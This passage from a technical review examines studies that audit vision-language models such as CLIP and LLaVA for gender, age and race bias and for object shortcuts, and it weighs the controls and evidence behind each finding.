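This rule is loose enough to select a feature that hardly distinguishes women from men. Suppose feature A is active in 91% of women and 88% of men, with an average activation of 2.0 among women. Feature B is active in 97% of women and 4% of men, with an average of 1.5 among women. Both pass, and the method picks A because its average is higher. The researchers show that the images that most strongly activate their chosen features belong to the expected groups, but this doesn't rule out weaker activity in everyone else.

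To edit an embedding v, DeBiasLens sets the chosen features to zero, lets the SAE rebuild the embedding as v̂, and mixes the two:

v′ = α v̂ + (1 − α) v

With the usual α of 0.6, a feature with an activation of 5 still has an activation of about 2 after it is switched off, because 40% of the original embedding remains. The other 60% has passed through the SAE and lost whatever the SAE can't reproduce. An edit can therefore change CLIP's behaviour even if the switched-off features have no effect on it.

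### Gender, age and race in CLIP

The researchers ranked FairFace photos by how well they matched neutral prompts and measured MaxSkew among the top 1,000, apparently on the same scale as the head-pruning study. The table gives gender skew for four kinds of prompt.

| | Adjectives | Occupations | Activities | Stereotypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, intact | 21.9 | 33.5 | 19.8 | 32.5 |
| Image features off | 14.2 | 21.5 | 20.0 | 18.3 |
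| Text features off | 7.1 | 16.2 | 14.2 | 8.1 |
| ViT-L/14, intact | 19.9 | 31.5 | 23.2 | 30.0 |
| Image features off | 12.0 | 20.4 | 17.2 | 11.2 |
| Text features off | 16.3 | 27.6 | 26.9 | 21.2 |

Skew fell in 14 of the 16 comparisons. For adjectives, the drop from 21.9 to 14.2 means the over-represented gender's share of the top photos fell from about 62% to 58%. Average gender skew also fell from 18.2 to 12.1 on two other sets of faces, so the features aren't specific to FairFace's photos.

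For the image encoder of ViT-B/16, An and colleagues also switched off random features. The table compares this with switching off the features for each attribute, all with α at 0.6. The values for the intact model come from adding back the changes listed in the supplement. (It prints those changes as percentages, but they match the differences in points exactly.)

| | Intact | Random off | Gender off | Age off | Race off |
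|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender skew | 21.9 | 14.1 | 13.9 | 13.8 | 14.0 |
| Age skew | 101.2 | 95.8 | 95.6 | 83.2 | 94.9 |
| Race skew | 62.2 | 61.0 | 60.9 | 59.1 | 55.8 |

Gender skew fell by 8.0 points when the gender features were switched off and by 7.8 when random features were switched off, so nearly all of the improvement comes from passing the embedding through the SAE. The paper's figures for the unedited model vary from 16.7 to 21.9, but the gap between gender and random features is tiny whichever baseline is right.

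The age features account for about 12.6 of the 18.0 points by which age skew fell, and the race features for about 5.2 of the 6.4 points by which race skew fell. The paper doesn't report how much the results varied across random draws. A random feature is also a weak control, because only about 20 of the thousands of features are active at once. A random one is therefore inactive in almost every image, and switching it off usually changes nothing. The features for other attributes are a better comparison, since they are active in most images of at least one group. Switching them off also reduced age and race skew much less than switching off the matching features did.

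Race is recorded using FairFace's seven labels: White, Black, Indian, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Middle Eastern and Latino Hispanic. The labels reflect how annotators perceived a face, and people with the same label may look very different. If MaxSkew is a logarithm, the most over-represented group appeared about 1.86 times as often as expected from its share of the photos before the edit, and about 1.75 times after it.

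Setting α to 1 lowered race skew to 43.5, compared with 57.6 for random features, and age skew to 72.7, compared with 90.1. But it also made the model much worse at other tasks. With the image SAE used for gender, accuracy on ImageNette, an easy test with ten kinds of object, fell from 99.5% to 59.1%, presumably because an SAE trained only on faces reproduces objects such as petrol pumps and parachutes badly. With α at 0.6, accuracy was still 97.5%.

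The random-feature table doesn't cover the text encoder. An and colleagues report that switching off gender features there barely affected other attributes, which suggests the intervention is more specific. However, gender skew for adjectives fell to a minimum of 7.1 at an α of 0.6, then rose to 13.2 at an α of 1, where none of the original embedding remained. Removing the features completely may push the prompt past neutral towards the other gender, or it may make the rebuilt text embedding less accurate in some other way.

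### Gender and age in multimodal assistants

DeBiasLens edits only the image encoder's output in the assistants, LLaVA-1.5-7B and InternVL2-8B. The first test, VLAGenderBias, consists of yes-or-no questions about the skills, occupations and character of people in 5,000 photos. Its bias score is the share of questions for which the answers differ significantly between men and women.

For LLaVA, this share fell from 0.62 to 0.50 at an α of 0.6. For InternVL2, the researchers report a reduction of 40 to 50%. LLaVA's score on MME, a general test of perception and reasoning, rose from 1,440 to 1,454 at an α of 0.6 but fell to 1,152 at an α of 1. InternVL2 lost about 2% of its MME perception score and 11% of its reasoning score at an α of 0.6.

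The second test, SBBench, shows two people and asks a question that the picture can't settle, so the right answer is "cannot be determined". An and colleagues used its gender and age questions. These are InternVL2's results at an α of 0.6, in percent correct:

| | Gender questions | Age questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 83.83 | 43.11 |
| Gender features off | 86.68 | 47.52 |
| Age features off | 86.60 | 47.52 |

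At an α of 1, the two edits give identical results, 87.87% and 48.51%. Either the paper reports the same run twice, or switching off either set of features has almost the same effect. The choice of features can matter somewhat, since age features chosen with a small set of synthetic images gave only 84.64% and 45.55%. But the improvement on gender questions can't be attributed specifically to gender features.

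The researchers report no control with random features for the assistants, so the SAE's imperfect copy of the image could explain much of the improvement. If the copy shows people less clearly, an assistant may answer "cannot be determined" more often, and its answers about men and women may become more alike. The researchers found race features in both assistants' image encoders but report no test of racial bias there.

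### Whether the biased results came from these features

If switching off the race features reduces skew more than switching off comparable features does, the race features influence the skew, but they aren't necessarily its main source. At the usual setting, 55.8 of the original 62.2 points of skew remain. Some of that may come from the 40% of the original embedding that the edit leaves in place, but 43.5 points remain even when the edit is applied at full strength.

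Combining edits also makes the source of the bias harder to locate. Switching off the race features lowered race skew by 6.4 points and switching off the age features lowered it by 3.1, but switching off both lowered it by 11.7, more than the sum of the separate effects. The bias evidently doesn't depend on the race features alone.

Information about race also remains after the edit. A classifier trained on the edited embeddings predicted FairFace's race labels with 70.8% accuracy, compared with 71.0% before the edit. Accuracy for gender fell from 95.9% to 95.2%. CLIP may not use everything a classifier can recover, but these results show that DeBiasLens did not remove race or gender information from the model.

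A feature that is active for a racial group may also respond to lighting, head coverings or hair, and CLIP's rankings may depend on those. Changing one of these properties in the photos would test this. Another useful test would be to add a feature to photos where it was inactive and check whether CLIP then ranks them as the original bias predicts. An and colleagues report mostly averages over many prompts, which don't show whether the edit corrected the most biased results.

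Switching features off can also increase bias. Bărbălau, Păduraru and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders*, trained an SAE on about 37 million mostly general images and tested it on gender in CelebA. When they chose features with a linear probe and set them to zero, the bias measure MaxSkew rose from 0.29 to 0.57, though with a large spread of 0.18. When they instead chose the features whose activations differed most between men and women, MaxSkew fell from 0.29 to 0.26.

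That second edit badly damaged hair-colour classification. For the worst-off group, the chance of ranking a correct example above an incorrect one fell from 0.75 to 0.53, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. This damage alone could explain the lower skew. Bărbălau and colleagues got a similar skew without it by removing a single gender direction, which they built from the weights the SAE uses to detect features.

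### Other evidence about race

*SEM* comes closest to a second test of race features in CLIP. In this study, Guimard, Bartsch and colleagues (2026), in *SEM*, edit the SAE features of text prompts. They score each feature from 0 to 1 for its relevance to the prompt and for how specific it is to a social group, then multiply its activation by

(1 + relevance − group score)²

and fill in the difference from the feature's typical activation on neutral prompts. A feature with a relevance of 0.3 and a group score of 0.9 is multiplied by 0.16, while one with scores of 0.9 and 0.1 is multiplied by 3.24.

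Guimard and colleagues report fairer retrieval and classification across four datasets covering ethnicity, gender and backgrounds. Their method weakens features for social groups but also strengthens features for words such as "doctor", so the better results don't show that the weakened features caused the bias. The same limitation applies to strengthening the bird heads on Waterbirds.

The closest test in multimodal assistants, from *Debiasing Large Vision-Language Models by Ablating Protected Attribute Representations* (Ratzlaff, Olson and colleagues, 2024), uses a direction built for the purpose. The researchers averaged LLaVA's activations when its answers mentioned race, subtracted its average activations on ordinary inputs, and removed the resulting direction throughout the model. Mentions of race in descriptions of real photos fell by 57 to 65%, depending on how they were counted.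 GPT-4o judged 64.3% of the descriptions accurate afterward, compared with 64.5% before.

A model that mentions race less often may still treat people differently because of it. *Debias your Large Multi-Modal Model at Test-Time via Non-Contrastive Visual Attribute Steering* (Ratzlaff, Olson and colleagues, 2024), a larger study by the same team, also counted negative descriptions per thousand for each perceived racial group. After the edit, the gap between the highest and lowest groups shrank from 20 to 14 for LLaVA and from 41 to 29 for Llama-3.2. Neither result is compared with the effect of editing a random direction. LLaVA also named the person's occupation 30% less often on the synthetic photos used for race, so the direction apparently encodes more than race.

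Most other evidence has either an intervention or a concept explanation, but not both:

- *Behaviour.* *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) cites earlier findings that CLIP misclassified Black people as non-human more often than other groups. *Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model* (2024) changed race, gender, age and expression in controlled face images, and changes of expression affected CLIP's judgements most for Black women. This is an input test without a concept explanation.
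- *Chest X-rays.* *RadDiff* (2026) describes in words what differs between images that a vision transformer assigns to different races, and attributes its predictions largely to non-biological cues. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, found that cropping images to the lungs can reduce racial shortcuts without lowering diagnostic performance, but they didn't use concept explanations.

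No published audit of a vision-language model seems to have found race through an open search for concepts and then confirmed by intervention that the model relied on it. DeBiasLens, SEM and the work on LLaVA all targeted race from the start.

### Grades

DeBiasLens's age and race features in CLIP's image encoder pass an *internal test*, because switching them off reduced skew for that attribute more than switching off random features or those for other attributes. The gender features in the same encoder are *named only*, because switching off random features reduced gender skew almost as much. The text encoder's gender features also reach *internal test*, but the evidence is weaker because there was no random control. In the assistants, switching features off changed the answers, but the finding that gender or age features were responsible is *named only*. None of the findings reaches *repair*,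 because the face rankings have no correct answers to improve and the better SBBench scores can't be traced to the named features.

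## Misleading objects in multimodal assistants

DeBiasLens changes features inside an assistant, but an auditor can also look for shortcuts using only the assistant's answers. *SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) did this for objects that often appear together, such as fire hydrants and streets. Llama-3.2 recognised hydrants 96% of the time in street scenes, but only 83% of the time in unusual places such as a warehouse.

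SpurLens doesn't examine the assistant's internals. One outside model proposes the concepts and another finds them in photos, so a concept's name doesn't describe anything inside the assistant.

### How SpurLens finds a cue

Suppose the object is a bird.

1. GPT-4 lists 32 things that often appear in pictures of birds.
2. More questions to GPT-4 filter out anything that is part of a bird, almost always accompanies one, looks like one, or is hard to see in a photo.
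3. OWLv2, a detector that can search for any object named in words, scores each photo for each remaining cue. The score is the confidence of its best match.
4. SpurLens ranks the photos by this score and takes the K highest and K lowest.
5. The assistant answers three versions of the question "Is there a bird in the image?" for each of these photos.
6. SpurLens computes a *Spurious Gap* for each cue and keeps the cue with the largest gap.

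There are two kinds of gap, one for photos that contain the object and one for photos that don't:

recognition gap = P(yes | object, cue) − P(yes | object, no cue)

hallucination gap = P(yes | no object, cue) − P(yes | no object, no cue)

Each P is the share of "yes" answers over K photos and three questions.

For the assistant LLaVA-1.6, the strongest cue for a bird was a feeder, with a hallucination gap of 18.3 percentage points. This means LLaVA wrongly reported a bird that much more often in photos with feeders than in photos without them. K was 100, so LLaVA gave 300 answers for each set of photos, and the gap amounts to 55 more false reports. The strongest cues for the other four assistants were a pond, a building, the sky and a bush, with gaps of 3.0 to 7.8 points.

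### Answers with and without the cue

The table gives the percentage of "yes" answers with the strongest cue and then without it, averaged over objects. COCO is a collection of images of everyday scenes with 80 labelled kinds of object, and the ImageNet columns cover 100 classes.

| | Object present, COCO | Object present, ImageNet | Object absent, COCO | Object absent, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
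| Qwen2-VL | 95.3 → 80.1 | 98.4 → 91.7 | 13.5 → 1.8 | 12.1 → 0.5 |
| Qwen3.5 | 96.9 → 86.4 | 97.0 → 83.3 | 6.8 → 0.3 | 18.8 → 1.9 |
| Llama-3.2 | 95.0 → 80.0 | 90.6 → 72.9 | 18.1 → 3.8 | 9.0 → 0.5 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 95.6 → 79.6 | 93.0 → 77.3 | 21.8 → 2.7 | 18.4 → 1.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.0 → 67.6 | 95.7 → 83.8 | 11.2 → 1.4 | 5.2 → 0.2 |

(The paper seems to have swapped Qwen3.5's two hallucination results. Its object-by-object COCO gaps for this model average about 16.5 points, which fits the ImageNet column.)

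Recognition also fell by 5.9 to 15.0 points on HardImageNet, a set of 15 classes with strong cues. The problem appeared in open-ended descriptions as well as yes-or-no questions. When Qwen2-VL described COCO photos, it mentioned the absent object in 8.8% of photos with the cue and 1.4% of those without it.

These averages are too high because SpurLens tries many cues and reports the largest gap. To measure this effect, Hosseini and colleagues ranked the photos at random 16 times and kept the largest recognition gap. On COCO, the random gaps averaged 8.4 to 10.6 points for the four assistants tested this way, more than half the size of the real ones. For Qwen2-VL on HardImageNet, the random gap was 5.3 points and the real one 5.9. The paper has no such baseline for hallucination.

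### Different photos, different contents

Hosseini and colleagues never added a cue to a photo or removed one. They compared different photos, which can differ in many other ways.

GPT-4o-mini's largest recognition gap on COCO was 67.2 points, between keyboards with a wrist rest and those without. A keyboard with a wrist rest is probably in plain view on a desk, while one without might be small, far away or half hidden. Some cues that the filters missed are parts of the object itself, such as a mirror for "motorcycle" and a turbine for "airplane", and an assistant is right to use them.

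Some answers counted as hallucinations may be correct because of how COCO labels objects. For each object, the COCO test used photos from the same broad category, so the photos for "sandwich" show other food. Llama-3.2's strongest cue for "sandwich" was mustard, with a gap of 67.7 points, but many of the photos with mustard presumably show hot dogs, which some people would call sandwiches. For four of the five assistants, the strongest cue for "cup" was tea, which is usually in a cup or similar container. The researchers excluded three objects that COCO often leaves unlabelled, but others may have the same problem. Even a photo with a feeder could include a small bird that the annotators missed.

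People who checked the detector's results agreed with it about 93% of the time on COCO. For 20 pairs of objects and cues, recognition gaps based on human labels had a correlation of 0.988 with those based on the detector. The cues are therefore mostly where SpurLens finds them, but these checks don't show that the cues cause the gaps.

One experiment did edit the input, but it removed the object rather than the cue. The researchers deleted the patches covering the object before the image encoder processed them, which avoids the choice of filler that complicates masking in CLIP. On COCO, three assistants still reported the object in 35% to 40% of photos with the strongest cue, 15% to 16% of those without, and at most 5.5% of blank images. Much of the evidence for these answers must come from the rest of the scene, though that includes traces of the object, such as shadows and the pose of someone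 holding it. The high-cue and low-cue photos also show different scenes, which limits the comparison between them.

### Warning the assistant

Hosseini and colleagues tried five prompting strategies on three assistants. Taking a majority vote over differently worded questions helped slightly. Telling the assistant to watch out for misleading backgrounds increased hallucination, from 12.5% to 24.6% for LLaVA on photos with a cue.

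When the models were first asked to describe the photo, LLaVA's hallucination rate fell to 5.6% and Qwen2-VL's fell from 9.5% to 4.0%. But both models also missed more objects in photos without the cue, and their recognition gaps grew from 6.2 points to 17.3 for LLaVA and 12.9 for Qwen2-VL. Naming the strongest cue in the prompt halved Qwen2-VL's hallucination rate but barely changed Llama-3.2's.

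Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, had more success with a prompt that asks the assistant to list potentially misleading features before answering. They collected 124 shortcuts from GPT-4o's mistakes, such as treating an umbrella in a sunny photo as a sign of rain. On the original photos, the prompt raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 16.1% to 41.9%, though random guessing would give 40.7%.

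Each candidate shortcut was tested on ten generated images with the cue and ten without, and was kept if accuracy differed by at least 30 points for any of three assistants. This test is lenient, because about a third of the candidates would pass even if no cue had any effect and each assistant got half the images right by chance. Of the 194 candidates, 124 passed, so most of the shortcuts are probably real, but some may not be.

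### Replacing an object in the same photo

In *Causal-HalBench*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) come closer to the test that SpurLens lacks. They used an image generator to replace one object in a COCO photo with something that rarely appears in such a scene, and left the rest of the photo in place. An edit might replace a skier with a bear. They then asked models about an object still in the photo, such as the skis, and about absent objects that often appear with the replaced one.

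*Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) repeats the test on newer assistants, including the last two in this table. The numbers are percentages of "yes" answers before and after the edit.

| | Object still present | Object absent |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 91.0 → 85.6 | 24.8 → 14.6 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 88.9 → 86.1 | 27.6 → 20.5 |
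| GPT-4o | 79.1 → 75.5 | 9.0 → 7.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 81.9 → 73.8 | 12.6 → 12.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 81.8 → 78.3 | 16.8 → 15.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 78.2 → 73.1 | 23.4 → 21.7 |

Both numbers fell for every assistant, as expected if the replaced object had been a cue. Most of the drops are much smaller than SpurLens's gaps, partly because SpurLens picks the strongest cue for each object.

Both drops could also result from the editing itself. If edited photos look odd, an assistant may answer "yes" less often to any question. The edit covers an enlarged area around the object, so removing the skier could also damage the skis. Xu and colleagues discarded poor images by hand, but asking about unrelated objects in the same photos would be a better check.

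Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, include a control of this kind in an audit of 40 open models. For each object, they find the five kinds of object most strongly associated with it in COCO, erase the object itself, and leave its companions in the photo. An assistant's reliance on context is

R = P(wrong | question about the erased object) − P(wrong | question about an unrelated absent object)

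Suppose someone erases a television from a photo of a living room. When asked both questions about the edited photo, an assistant reports a television 40% of the time and a fork 5% of the time. R is the difference, 0.35, which a general tendency to answer "yes" can't explain.

Traces of the erased television could still explain some of the effect. But reliance measured on edited photos also predicted which of 18 assistants hallucinated most on *unedited* COCO photos, even after accounting for their tendency to answer "yes", and editing traces are unlikely to produce that result. The audit doesn't show which of the accompanying objects is responsible, because they all stay in the photo. Testing the sofa as a cue would require erasing it too.

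*GHOST* (2025) instead uses an image generator to insert misleading cues until assistants report objects that are not in the image. The results show that inserted cues can cause hallucinations, but they are weak evidence about whether ordinary objects such as feeders do, because the method designs its cues for that purpose.

### Training the association away

The 2026 study that repeated the object-replacement test also presents PURGE, a method meant to repair assistants. In its most successful version, a language model proposes cues and a detector finds them, much as in SpurLens. Fine-tuning then makes the assistant less likely to answer "yes" for photos with the cue but not the object, while preserving its answers for photos with the object but not the cue. The image encoder stays frozen during fine-tuning.

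On new photos, worst-group accuracy rose from 32.0% to 60.1% for LLaVA-1.6, from 46.3% to 62.8% for Qwen3-VL-8B, and from 47.5% to 59.2% for Qwen3.5-9B. Answering "no" more often couldn't produce these gains by itself, because the assistant would then miss objects that are present.

Part of the gain may come from practice with yes-or-no questions about COCO objects. LLaVA's accuracy also rose from 67.2% to 98.1% on a standard set of questions in which the absent objects are chosen at random, so misleading co-occurring objects should matter little. The study doesn't report a control fine-tuned on the same photos with the groups assigned at random, which would show how much the cues contribute.

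Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on generated images of some shortcuts and tested it on other shortcuts. Accuracy rose from 35.2% to 78.4%, but performance on ordinary questions fell by about 14 points. They suggest that assistants rely on such shortcuts for some of their usual accuracy. That is plausible, since images of streets are more likely to contain hydrants.

None of this work locates a cue inside an assistant. Hosseini and colleagues did train linear probes on the output of Qwen2-VL's image encoder, and found recognition gaps about as large on average as the full assistant's. But the two sets of gaps had a correlation of only 0.25 across classes, so the encoder is probably only part of the explanation. *Towards Interpretable Hallucination Analysis and Mitigation in LVLMs via Contrastive Neuron Steering* (2026) intervenes on sparse-autoencoder features in an assistant's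 image encoder. Zeroing the features that are always active changed accuracy only from 84.63% to 84.68%, and zeroing random ones lowered it to 84.31%. These interventions test broad types of feature, and no published audit seems to have found the feature for a specific object, such as a feeder, and then shown that removing it stops an assistant from reporting the bird.

The individual cues identified with SpurLens, including the feeder, pass only the weakest form of *input test*, which compares different real photos. The general finding that assistants rely on companion objects passes a stronger *input test* because it was tested with edited photos. PURGE extends the evidence for this finding to *repair*, but without a control for the extra training.

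## Hidden gender associations in multimodal assistants

An audit of an assistant's answers alone can miss associations that show up only in its activations. A study from May 2026 looked for these in pictures that don't show the worker's gender, for example because they are in full protective gear or facing away. For several occupations, the activations in the middle layers leaned towards words for women, yet the assistants usually answered "male".

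The researchers used Gemini 2.5 Flash to generate more than 800 such images covering 15 occupations, and tested four open models: Qwen2-VL-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B and InternVL2.5-8B. The audit of CLIP's occupation predictions used photos of visible men and women, but here there is no correct answer, so the test can only show what an assistant assumes when it has to guess.

### Pressing the assistants to choose

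Under open-ended prompts, the assistants mostly avoided naming a gender. Three of the four never named one for hairdressers, babysitters, preschool teachers or makeup artists, and the fourth named no gender in 63% to 92% of those images, depending on the occupation. The researchers then made the assistants choose between "male" and "female". The table lists the four assistants' results from lowest to highest.

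| Occupation | Women in the US workforce (%) | "Male" answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Hairdresser | 92.0 | 88, 88, 92, 97 |
| Babysitter | 93.2 | 72, 72, 83, 97 |
| Preschool teacher | 97.1 | 40, 47, 53, 73 |
| Makeup artist | 98.0 | 12, 12, 20, 40 |

For stereotypically male occupations, every answer was "male", except for pilots (58% to 88%).

These guesses don't simply follow the labour market, since an assistant that reproduced real-world occupational imbalances here would call most hairdressers women. *Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) found that 22 open assistants did reproduce such imbalances.

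### The Latent Association Leaning Score

An assistant turns an image into *image tokens*, vectors that each represent a small area of the image. These tokens pass through the language model's layers alongside the words of the prompt. The Latent Association Leaning Score (LALS) measures whether an image token at a given layer is closer to text about women or text about men.

LALS compares images with text using LatentLens, a method from Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026). They ran about three million captions through a language model and stored the vectors it computed for the words at several layers. LatentLens describes an image token by its closest matches among these vectors. For example, a patch of a tower might match "clocks" in "stone tower with gold clocks". LALS uses this shared space to compare image tokens with 21 female terms, such as "woman", "she" and "actress", and 21 male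 terms.

As a simplified example, suppose that at one layer the average vector is (0.8, 0.6) for the female terms and (0.6, 0.8) for the male terms. An image token showing part of a nurse's scrubs has the vector (1, 0). Its cosine similarity is 0.8 to the female average and 0.6 to the male average, so its score is 0.8 − 0.6 = +0.2, a female leaning. A token showing a bare wall has the vector (1, 1), which is equally similar to both averages, so it scores 0.

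Most of a picture, like the wall, leans only weakly in either direction, so the researchers average only the 5% of tokens that lean most strongly. In an image with 100 tokens, that leaves five. If they score +0.20, +0.15, +0.10, −0.10 and +0.05, the average is +0.08. Averaging all 100 would give only +0.004 if the others scored zero. The researchers do this at every layer, express the results as percentages, and treat anything between −15% and +15% as neutral.

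They also checked that the score responds to visible gender. A picture of an empty kitchen scored close to zero. Inserting a man or a woman moved the score towards that gender, with the change concentrated on the inserted figure. A picture of a construction site gave the same result.

### Female in the middle layers, male in the answer

The researchers sorted occupations into three groups by the sign of the score in the middle layers and by the more common forced answer across all four assistants.

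| Examples | Middle layers | Final layer | Forced answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighter, construction worker | Male | Usually more strongly male | 100% male |
| Nurse, makeup artist | Female, peaking at +50% to +80% | Lower but still female | Mostly female |
| Florist, hairdresser, preschool teacher | Female, +25% to +40% | Near zero or male | Mostly male |

No occupation leaned male in the middle layers but got mostly female answers. The researchers describe this as an asymmetric filter, in which the male signal grows through the layers while the female signal peaks partway and then falls. The fall was strongest in InternVL2.5 and mildest in LLaVA, where the female signal shrank towards zero without becoming male. The base version of Qwen2-VL showed a milder fall than the instruction-tuned version, so instruction tuning may strengthen the pattern but didn't create it.

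An auditor who read only the middle layers would have predicted "female" for hairdressers, but the assistants answered "male" at least 88% of the time. The mismatch is much weaker for preschool teachers. For them, the assistants answered "male" 53% of the time on average, and two of the four chose "female" more often than "male".

The internal leaning could still matter in systems that use the activations without generating an answer, such as image search. In a preliminary test, the researchers compared the ambiguous pictures with reference images of visible men and women. About 70% to 80% of the closest matches for florists and preschool teachers were women, compared with almost none for construction workers. But the women in the reference images were in indoor service settings and the men were doing physical work outdoors, so the matches may partly reflect similar scenery.

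A model's activations and answers also differ on questions that have a right answer. In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the colour, material or shape of objects in photos. At each layer, their probe checks whether the image tokens for an object match the right word better than competing words, such as "red" rather than "green" for a traffic light. It also checks that the tokens represent the object itself. By this measure, the evidence for the right answer was present in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's.

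The probe can also be wrong, so Veikherman and colleagues calculated a lower bound on the share of errors that contain the evidence. They did this by making the evidence harder to see, for example by blurring the object. Suppose the probe finds no evidence in 16% of errors, and in 70% of the same images after blurring. If it reports no evidence at least as often when the evidence is truly absent as when it is blurred, then at most 16/70, or 23%, of the errors lack the evidence, and at least 77% contain it. The actual lower bounds were 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen.

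They also increased the model's attention to the object. This corrected errors twice as often when the probe had found evidence than when it hadn't, which supports the idea that the models had failed to use that evidence. For the ambiguous workers, however, a female leaning is only an association, so an assistant that ignores it hasn't overlooked anything that can be determined from the picture.

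### Removing and adding gender information

LALS also tested whether the middle layers' gender leaning affects the answer. For Qwen2-VL, it computed a gender direction by subtracting the average embedding of the male terms from that of the female terms. It then removed this direction from every image token at layer 16, using 20 images for each of seven occupations.

The internal score fell by 60% to 90% for the occupations with a female leaning. These are the percentages of "female" answers before and after the edit for five occupations:

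| Occupation | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 65 | 30 |
| Preschool teacher | 60 | 40 |
| Librarian | 50 | 40 |
| Pilot | 45 | 30 |
| Firefighter | 0 | 0 |

The nurse result is the strongest, but it is a change of only seven images, and the librarian result is a change of two. The pilot result doesn't fit the researchers' explanation well. They report that none of the stereotypically male occupations developed a female association that later disappeared, so there should have been little female signal to remove from the pilot images. The edit may simply push answers towards "male". Removing a random direction of the same kind would test this, but the researchers don't report that control.

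In the second experiment, the researchers computed the average difference between image tokens from pictures of visible women and visible men. They then added it to the tokens of ambiguous images, using 30 images for each of three occupations that had a female leaning but mostly male answers. In Qwen2-VL, adding it at the middle layers raised the share of "female" answers from about 22% to 100%. In LLaVA, the share reached about 97% before stronger edits damaged the model's output. As a control, the researchers added a random vector of the same length, which changed the results by only a few points.

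So gender information in the middle layers can influence the answer. A strong default towards "male" would explain both this influence and the finding that the internal leaning often predicts the wrong answer. Suppose the default contributes −2 to a total and the image's female association contributes +1, and a logistic function turns the total into the probability of answering "female". The total of −1 gives a probability of 27%. Removing the association lowers this to 12%, and adding 3 to the original total raises it to 88%. LALS would detect the +1 from the image but not the −2 from the default.

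This explanation doesn't require any later layer to suppress the female signal. It would also account for the missing fourth group, since a strong male default makes it unlikely that a male-leaning occupation would get mostly female answers.

### Whether the later layers suppress the female signal

Neither edit directly tests the claim that the signal is suppressed after the middle layers. The ablation shows the effect of removing the signal at layer 16, not how later layers process it. The researchers say they haven't identified the components responsible for the fall.

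Adding the female direction at late layers had no effect on the answers. If the loss of female information from late image tokens caused the male answers, putting it back should have helped. But activations are several times larger in those layers, so the same edit was proportionally weaker there, and a stronger one might have worked.

The assistant may no longer be using the image tokens at that point. *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024) blocked attention between parts of the input and found that image information reaches the question's tokens in the lower-to-middle layers. In the middle layers, this information then moves to the last position, where the model produces its answer. In *When Token Pruning is Worse than Random*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this another way by deleting every image token partway through the network. On three relatively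 simple benchmarks, Qwen2.5-VL-7B did best when they deleted the tokens at layer 20. Reading text in images required the tokens until about layer 27.

If "male or female?" behaves like one of the simpler tasks, a drop in the female signal late in the network comes after the assistant has extracted the information it needs from the picture. Deleting the tokens at different layers and repeating the gender question would test this.

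The question also can't affect the image tokens. In these models the image comes before the question, and each token can use information only from earlier positions, as Veikherman and colleagues point out. The image tokens therefore go through the same changes whether the user asks for a description or insists on a gender, so a fall in their female signal can't explain why an assistant declines to guess in one case and answers "male" in the other.

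The fall may also come partly from the measurement. Krojer and colleagues found that image tokens change very little from layer to layer, which is hard to reconcile with a sharp loss of gender information near the output. If LALS compares them with text vectors that do change, the score could fall even if the image tokens keep most of their information. LatentLens's descriptions are also imperfect. GPT-5 judged 55% to 62% of image tokens interpretable on average in Qwen2-VL-7B and LLaVA-1.5-7B, and Krojer and colleagues didn't study whether those interpretations affect a model's behaviour. The LALS paper acknowledges that it doesn't test how much its layer-by-layer results depend on this projection.

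In *Do Vision Language Models Need to Process Image Tokens?*, Ghosh, Babu and Agarwal (2026) replaced a later layer's image tokens with those from an earlier layer of the same model, leaving the text tokens unchanged. Captions kept nearly the same meaning, even when the layers were far apart. Doing this with the ambiguous workers could help settle whether the suppression claim is right. It would restore the female signal at full strength in the late layers, so if the claim is right, the assistants should answer "female" more often.

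### Changing the colour of the clothes

The researchers also changed the colour of one item of clothing in pictures of construction workers and nurses, keeping the pose and scene the same. At layer 8 of Qwen2-VL, a pink hat roughly halved the construction workers' male leaning but didn't reverse it. Pink scrubs more than doubled the nurses' female leaning compared with blue scrubs.

This *input test* of the internal score shows that colour affects what LALS measures. The researchers report no change in the assistant's answers, so the test doesn't show that an assistant would call a nurse in pink scrubs a woman more often. Colour might also change the score even if the model doesn't use colour as a sign of gender, since text about women and text about pink clothes may have similar vectors for other reasons.

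Most of these results come from generated images. The researchers repeated the layer-by-layer analysis on ten real photos each for construction workers and nurses. For construction workers, the scores across layers closely matched those from generated images, with a correlation of 0.90. For nurses, the correlation was 0.64, which was not statistically significant, and the nurse set also included doctors.

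The finding that gender information in the middle layers affects answers passes an *internal test*. The evidence that adding this information changes answers is better than the evidence that removing it does. The researchers tested adding it in two models with a random control. The claim that later layers produce the answer "male" by suppressing a female association is *named only*.

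## How audits miss shortcuts and how confirmations mislead

LALS measures gender associations because its designers chose gender terms in advance. An auditor who doesn't know which cue to test may find nothing, even in a model that depends heavily on a shortcut. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) showed this for ordinary image classifiers, before the CLIP audits described so far.

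### Planted signals in X-ray and dog classifiers

The researchers trained classifiers to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis in knee X-rays and name dog breeds. They added an artificial signal to one class of training images: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. To check that a model had learned the signal, they added it to test images that the model had assigned to other classes. If more than 85% switched to the class with the signal, they called the model spurious. For a normal model, fewer than 10% switched for any of the signals.

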